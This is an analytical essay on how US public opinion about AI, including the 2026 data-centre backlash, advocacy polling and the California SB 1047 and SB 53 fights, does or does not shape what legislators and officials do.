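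Reason reports, however, that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Strategists may have used those advertisements in districts that were already difficult for Democrats, so this does not prove that the message failed. Reason suggests another explanation, that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats had less of a contrast to advertise.

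#### Republicans who opposed data centres

Most Republicans in the CBS exit polls opposed having a data centre in their area, yet most of them voted for Republican candidates. In ABC's figures, only 6% of Republicans voted Democratic for any reason, which is about 2% of all voters. Even if all of them did so because of data centres, they would make up about one in nine of the Republicans who opposed a local one.

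In a general election for a safe seat, the Republican Party can probably support data centres without losing many of its own voters. In a close race, however, 2% of voters could decide the result, as they did in the invented district.

Republican politicians may have had an incentive to listen to voters' concerns about data centres even though few Republicans switched parties. If both parties' candidates had already turned against data centres, Republican voters could get what they wanted without switching, and the politicians may have changed position because they feared losing votes. Exit polls also miss people who stayed at home. Before the election, Kiley and colleagues found that supporters of Democratic candidates were 17 points more likely than supporters of Republicans to be extremely motivated to vote. Some Republicans may have stayed at home partly because of data centres, although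 they had many other possible reasons.

The local measures came closer to isolating the issue, because a Republican could vote to restrict data centres and still support every Republican on the ballot. The lopsided results are a much clearer warning to local officials than the congressional vote is to members of Congress. But the results come only from places where somebody had put a measure on the ballot, and opposition may have been unusually strong there.

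### Data centres and catastrophic risk

The backlash against data centres does not show that voters want protection from AI catastrophe, because someone can oppose a data centre without believing that AI could escape human control, and vice versa. When the University of Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental harm, such as water use, and 15% mentioned quality of life, including noise. Harvard's Salata Institute found that the perceived effect on a community's quality of life was nearly three times as important to people's views as anything else it measured. The link between electricity prices and those views fell by about half after the analysis accounted for pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life.

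Opinion on data centres has also shifted without a similar change in general concern about AI. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that voters' support for building them across the country fell from 65% in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026, while opposition rose from 14% to 53%. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI barely changed. If fear of AI had caused the backlash, that share should have risen too.

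Partisanship also affects views of data centres. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* describes a survey in which half of adults supported building more of them when the question did not mention the president. Support was lower when the question presented the expansion as Trump's plan, although the dangers of the AI systems inside are the same either way.

Party is a much better guide to a candidate's position on data centres than on AI safety. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. The two parties' averages were close on safety and on regulation, so a voter who wants stricter safety tests has to find out what her own candidates think.

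Even polls about AI's dangers often don't measure worry about catastrophe separately from other worries. Navigator asked people to choose their top two concerns, and 44% chose "safety and security", more than any other option. That option combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so a person worried only about fraudulent phone calls would have chosen it too.

The University of Massachusetts researchers argue that concern about data centres gives Democrats an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on their agenda in the new Congress. This concern does give them a reason to restrict data centres, which could slow AI development by limiting companies' computing power. It is much less certain to give them a reason to require safety tests, because a legislator could satisfy most of these voters by keeping data centres out of their towns.

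## What officeholders do with public opinion on AI

Voters' opinions can influence a legislator's decision only if she learns what they are, believes the evidence, and expects to gain by acting on it. If a poll reaches half of legislators, half of those believe it, and a fifth of the believers see an advantage in changing their vote, the poll will sway about one legislator in 20. Political scientists have tested the first two steps in experiments on issues other than AI.

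### Telling legislators what voters want

In 2008 New Mexico's legislature held a special summer session on the governor's spending proposals. In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion. Because they were chosen at random, the difference is unlikely to be due to their already being more attentive to voters.

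The survey was unusually large, with an average of about 150 respondents in each of New Mexico's 70 House districts. An ordinary state poll of 1,000 people would include only about 14 per district, too few to give a member a useful estimate of local opinion. But the legislature has only 112 members, so at most 56 could have received results. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 19 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the information had an effect, but weaker evidence of its size.

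Legislators might also share such information with each other. In 2014 the political scientist Alexander Coppock reanalysed the experiment and estimated that its total effect was nearly twice as large once he allowed for information spreading between like-minded members. Coppock (2016) later explained in *Information Spillovers* that a coding error had made all the legislators look equally close in ideology. After correcting it, he found too little evidence to conclude that the information had spread. The correction does not undermine the finding about legislators who received the results directly, but an advocacy group cannot assume that briefing a few members will inform the rest.

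### Why legislators misjudge their constituents

Telling legislators what their constituents think can change their votes only if they don't already know, and often they don't. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) draws on 3,765 surveys of American politicians from 2012 and 2014. It compares the politicians' estimates of local opinion on nine issues with estimates from a large national survey. Politicians in both parties overestimated support for conservative positions, by more than 20 percentage points on issues such as gun control. Republicans made the larger errors. Even in districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average thought their constituents opposed it by three to one.

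The politicians' estimates were strongly correlated with real opinion, so they were not simply guessing. But suppose support for a policy is 45%, 55% and 65% in three districts, and their legislators estimate 25%, 35% and 45%. The estimates rank the districts correctly, yet the legislators in the second and third districts wrongly believe that most of their constituents oppose the policy.

Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians form their impressions partly from the people who contact them. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House to express an opinion. A legislator's mail is in effect a survey with severe nonresponse bias. If 70% of a district supports an AI law, but opponents are four times as likely to write, only 37% of the letters will support it.

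The bias need not favour conservatives when the issue is AI, and Broockman and Skovron say its direction could change. Legislators could underestimate support for regulation if they hear mostly from software companies, or overestimate it if they hear mostly from opponents of a data centre. Researchers could test this by asking legislators to guess what share of their constituents support a particular AI law and comparing the guesses with district polls.

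Legislators' misjudgments of public opinion have proved difficult to correct. In two field experiments reported in 2021, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 legislators to view an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no better than others at estimating what their constituents thought.

A Swiss study had more success. *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate*, an article from the Midwest Political Science Association, reports that prompts made legislators' beliefs about voters more accurate. The prompts were designed to stop legislators from judging how common an opinion was by how easily examples came to mind.

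These results are compatible with the New Mexico experiment. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators figures on public opinion about an upcoming vote, and measured their votes rather than their beliefs. Kalla and Porter offered figures on established issues, where legislators probably already had firm impressions of public opinion. An AI bill that few constituents have mentioned is more like the New Mexico spending proposals, so a district poll on it could have an unusually large effect. That effect may shrink as legislators come to see AI as a partisan issue.

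### Whether average citizens influence policy

A legislator who knows what voters want can still do something else. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They compared the views of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups with what the government did over the following four years. Middle-income people had almost no influence after accounting for the other two groups. Changes happened about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported them, and about 45% of the time when four in five did.

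Average citizens may still often get what they want, because they usually agree with the affluent. When J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the data in 2017, they found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle on 47%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few cases. However, counting majorities treats a disagreement of 51% against 49% the same as one of 80% against 20%, so it could miss an advantage for the affluent on the issues that divide the groups most.

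Gilens and Page also found that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. This result is less disputed and more useful for judging AI policy. American government has many points at which someone can stop a proposal, so a popular bill can fail without any unusual influence from the rich, and a single failed AI bill is weak evidence that politicians ignore public opinion.

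### What officials themselves think about AI

Officeholders have their own opinions about AI, and voters may only be pushing them in a direction they already favour. The survey of local officials by Hatz and colleagues is the most detailed source on those opinions, though it is now more than three years old. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys American officials, drew random samples from its list of elected officials in counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents. It obtained 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The article gives no response rate, so readers cannot judge how large the nonresponse bias could be. Respondents came from somewhat larger, more educated and more Democratic places than officials in general, although 57% of respondents were Republicans.

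Officials' support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74% between the two waves. The margin of error on that increase is about six points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100. Hatz and colleagues report in the preprint that the share expecting a negative effect rose from 35% to 55%.

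Support for particular policies did not change significantly. Across both waves, 80% of officials favoured stricter data privacy rules and 72% favoured rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, while 58% rejected a universal basic income. Officials may have become more supportive of regulation in general without becoming more supportive of any specific rule. But the survey could also have missed real changes, because each person saw only five of the 15 policies. That left about 170 answers per policy in each wave, so a shift of ten points could be chance.

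In the combined sample, 57% of officials thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, and 54% did not feel informed enough to make such decisions. After the fights over data centres in 2026, far fewer would probably call them unlikely.

CivicPulse also ran an earlier survey, in October 2020, which Horowitz and Kahn (2021) analysed in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*. The survey reached 690 local officials, 135 of whom answered only part of it, and was more about adopting AI than regulating it.

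State legislators are harder to survey. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 and heard from 129 offices, just under 2%. The sample was fairly representative of legislators as a whole, with slightly too many Republicans, but the respondents may still have differed from other legislators in their interest in AI. Jacobson and colleagues conclude from the survey and from case studies of state laws that the parties cooperated early on because neither had an established position on AI. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more organised and AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties.

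More recent surveys suggest that many legislators are still undecided. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll in March that 40 of Ohio's 132 state legislators answered. Most of the 40 used AI in their legislative work, but there was still confusion over how to regulate it and who should do so. Undecided legislators have more reason to consult polls than those who have already promised their votes, but lobbyists can also persuade them more easily.

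Congressional aides read much of the evidence before members do. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57% of surveyed aides wanted both federal and state regulation of AI, with almost no difference between the parties, and 37% wanted only federal regulation. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 86% thought government, rather than private industry, should take the lead. That figure is the average of 77% for Republican aides and 96% for Democratic aides, so it is accurate for aides as a whole only if the parties employ equal numbers. HillFaith gives no sample size for either result.

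People can want a law without expecting it to pass. In the survey of senior congressional staff that Punchbowl News published in spring 2026, only 11% thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended, while 43% thought it was likely to pass online protections for children. Low expectations can be self-fulfilling, because members have little reason to spend time on a bill that their aides think will fail.

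### Polling as advocacy

Campaign groups pay for many of the AI polls that reach legislators. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) says openly that the field needs an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and it plans to use polling to build relationships with lawmakers and put pressure on them. AIPI's joint poll with a sceptic showed that an organisation can want to change opinion and still measure it accurately.

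Some advocacy polls cover competitive districts, where politicians are most at risk of losing. In January 2026, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 2,830 likely voters about House races for *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*. The poll's press release quotes an official of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, saying that voters want legislation now. The sample is large, but if it covered 40 districts equally, each would have only about 70 respondents and a margin of error of about 12 points. A House member could learn from the poll that voters in competitive districts are generally worried about AI, but she would learn little about her own district.

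The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, polled the districts of Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The two members of Congress were sponsoring a bill to stop states from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models. The group published the results in *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026).

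| | Obernolte's district | Trahan's district |
|---|---|---|
| Likely voters surveyed, May 2026 | 866 | 637 |
| Reported margin of error | 3.3 points | 3.9 points |
| Opposed weakening laws on catastrophic AI risk | 56% | 63% |
| Less likely to back a candidate who supported weakening them | 43% | 58% |
| Opposed weakening chatbot laws | 58% | 71% |
| Less likely to back a candidate who supported weakening them | 53% | 66% |

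The margins of error exactly match the formula for simple random samples of those sizes, so they don't account for weighting. Wording is a bigger problem. The press release describes the bill as weakening state protections, but the bill's supporters could describe it as replacing conflicting state laws with one national standard. A question that included both descriptions might have drawn less opposition.

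The "less likely" figures also exaggerate the electoral danger. If 40% of a district's voters would never support the incumbent, all of them could say that her position made them less likely to vote for her, and she would lose no votes. At least 13% of Obernolte's surveyed constituents opposed weakening the catastrophic-risk laws but did not say they would hold support for weakening them against a candidate.

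Butler and Nickerson also sent legislators results from their own districts, but a press release reaches journalists and possible challengers as well, who learn from it that a legislator may be vulnerable. She might therefore change her position even if she already knew what her constituents thought, or disbelieved the poll.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology, used a national poll to oppose an earlier proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% of 1,022 voters opposed including the ban in a budget bill, while 81% agreed with a statement that AI brings risks and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". A sponsor can choose which result from a poll to put in its headline, and these two differ by 22 points. The nonprofit had already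 organised 77 groups against the ban, and the Tech Oversight Project had led more than 40 groups in lobbying Trahan, so in both cases the poll was one part of a wider campaign.

### How selective publication skews the record

A sponsor does not have to publish every poll it pays for. If it releases only those that support its position, the public record will be misleading even when every published poll used a good sample and a fair question.

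Suppose support for an AI bill averages 50% across all reasonable ways of asking about it, with a standard deviation of six points. A group that tests five independent versions and publishes the most favourable will report 57% on average, while an opposing group that publishes the least favourable of five will report 43%. If only supporters can afford polls, averaging more of their published polls will not bring the result closer to 50%, because each poll was selected in the same way.

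Reporting just the most favorable poll misleads less when the polls differ only because of random sampling. If the standard deviation is two points instead of six, the best of five results averages about 52%. A sponsor that repeats the same poll until it gets a favorable result is therefore less of a concern than one that tries many wordings, bills or districts and reports the best result.

A legislator should also give a published poll less weight if she suspects that there are unpublished ones. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that most of her constituents oppose a bill. A single poll would find majority opposition 90% of the time if it exists and 20% of the time if it does not, so that result should raise her estimate to about 82%. But if the poll's sponsor was prepared to try five independent wordings and publish the first that found opposition, it would almost certainly get that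 result if most constituents were opposed, and would get it 67% of the time if they were not. The same published result should then raise her estimate to only about 60%.

There is no evidence that AIPI, the Tech Oversight Project or Common Sense Media has hidden unfavourable polls, but outsiders could not easily find out if they had. The Tech Oversight Project would have had little reason to publish a poll showing that Obernolte's constituents agreed with him. Sponsors could remove the suspicion that they hide unfavourable results by registering a poll's questions before interviewing anyone and promising to publish all the answers. Hatz and colleagues did part of this by filing their analysis plan before analysing their data. Writing questions jointly with an opponent, as AIPI did in 2024, deals with biased wording, but it prevents selective publication only if both sides also agree in advance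 to release the results.

### Two California bills and a federal ban

The passage and veto of California's Senate Bill 1047 do not establish whether polls influenced politicians, because neither decision shows what they would have done if the polls had been different. Most polls that mentioned the case for the bill found majority support. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, on 29 September 2024. Counting the veto as evidence that politicians ignore polls would mean also counting the legislature's vote as evidence that they follow them.

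Newsom also had less to fear from California voters than most legislators did, because term limits prevented him from running for governor again. Few people choose candidates based on AI policy, so he could have believed every poll showing support for the bill and still expected no penalty for a veto.

A year later, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, a narrower law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It omits the earlier bill's provisions on liability for catastrophic harm and its requirement for outside audits.

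Public support alone cannot easily explain why the 2024 bill failed and the 2025 bill became law, because polls had already found majorities for the first. Newsom's stated reasons do not fully explain it either. He objected that the 2024 bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, but the 2025 law also applies to models above a certain size. The expert report he commissioned after the veto may have persuaded him, and the new bill required much less of companies.

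Lobbying is a strong rival explanation. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the 2024 bill, while Anthropic endorsed the 2025 one. The later bill dropped the provisions that companies most disliked, as one would expect if lobbying had decided the terms. Public opinion could still have helped to keep the issue on the agenda. Voters told pollsters that they wanted safety rules, but few can have had a view on who should be liable for what, so Newsom could satisfy most of them with either bill. On this account, voters influence whether a law passes, but its terms depend more on companies. The two bills fit that account but do not prove it, since Newsom might have preferred the weaker law without any lobbying.

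In July 2025, about a month after Common Sense Media published its poll, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed federal ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. This time the politicians did what most voters said they wanted, but state officials in both parties had also fought the ban. Blocking a change is also easier than making one, which helped the ban's opponents and had worked against supporters of regulation in California. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counts two failed attempts in Congress to override state AI laws, but the White House proposed another federal framework to do so in March 2026.

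Campaign money could outweigh public opinion when legislators vote on AI in future. In August 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. A legislator who would gain less than one percentage point by supporting a popular AI law could reasonably worry more about a large advertising campaign against her.

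The influence of that money is hard to measure. Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, so a link between donations and votes does not show that the donations changed any votes. Money can also have an effect without being spent, if a legislator drops a bill because she has seen what happened to a colleague. The influence of polls is easier to test. Before votes on AI bills in several states, researchers could send district poll results to a random half of the legislators, as Butler and Nickerson did, and see whether the two halves voted differently.
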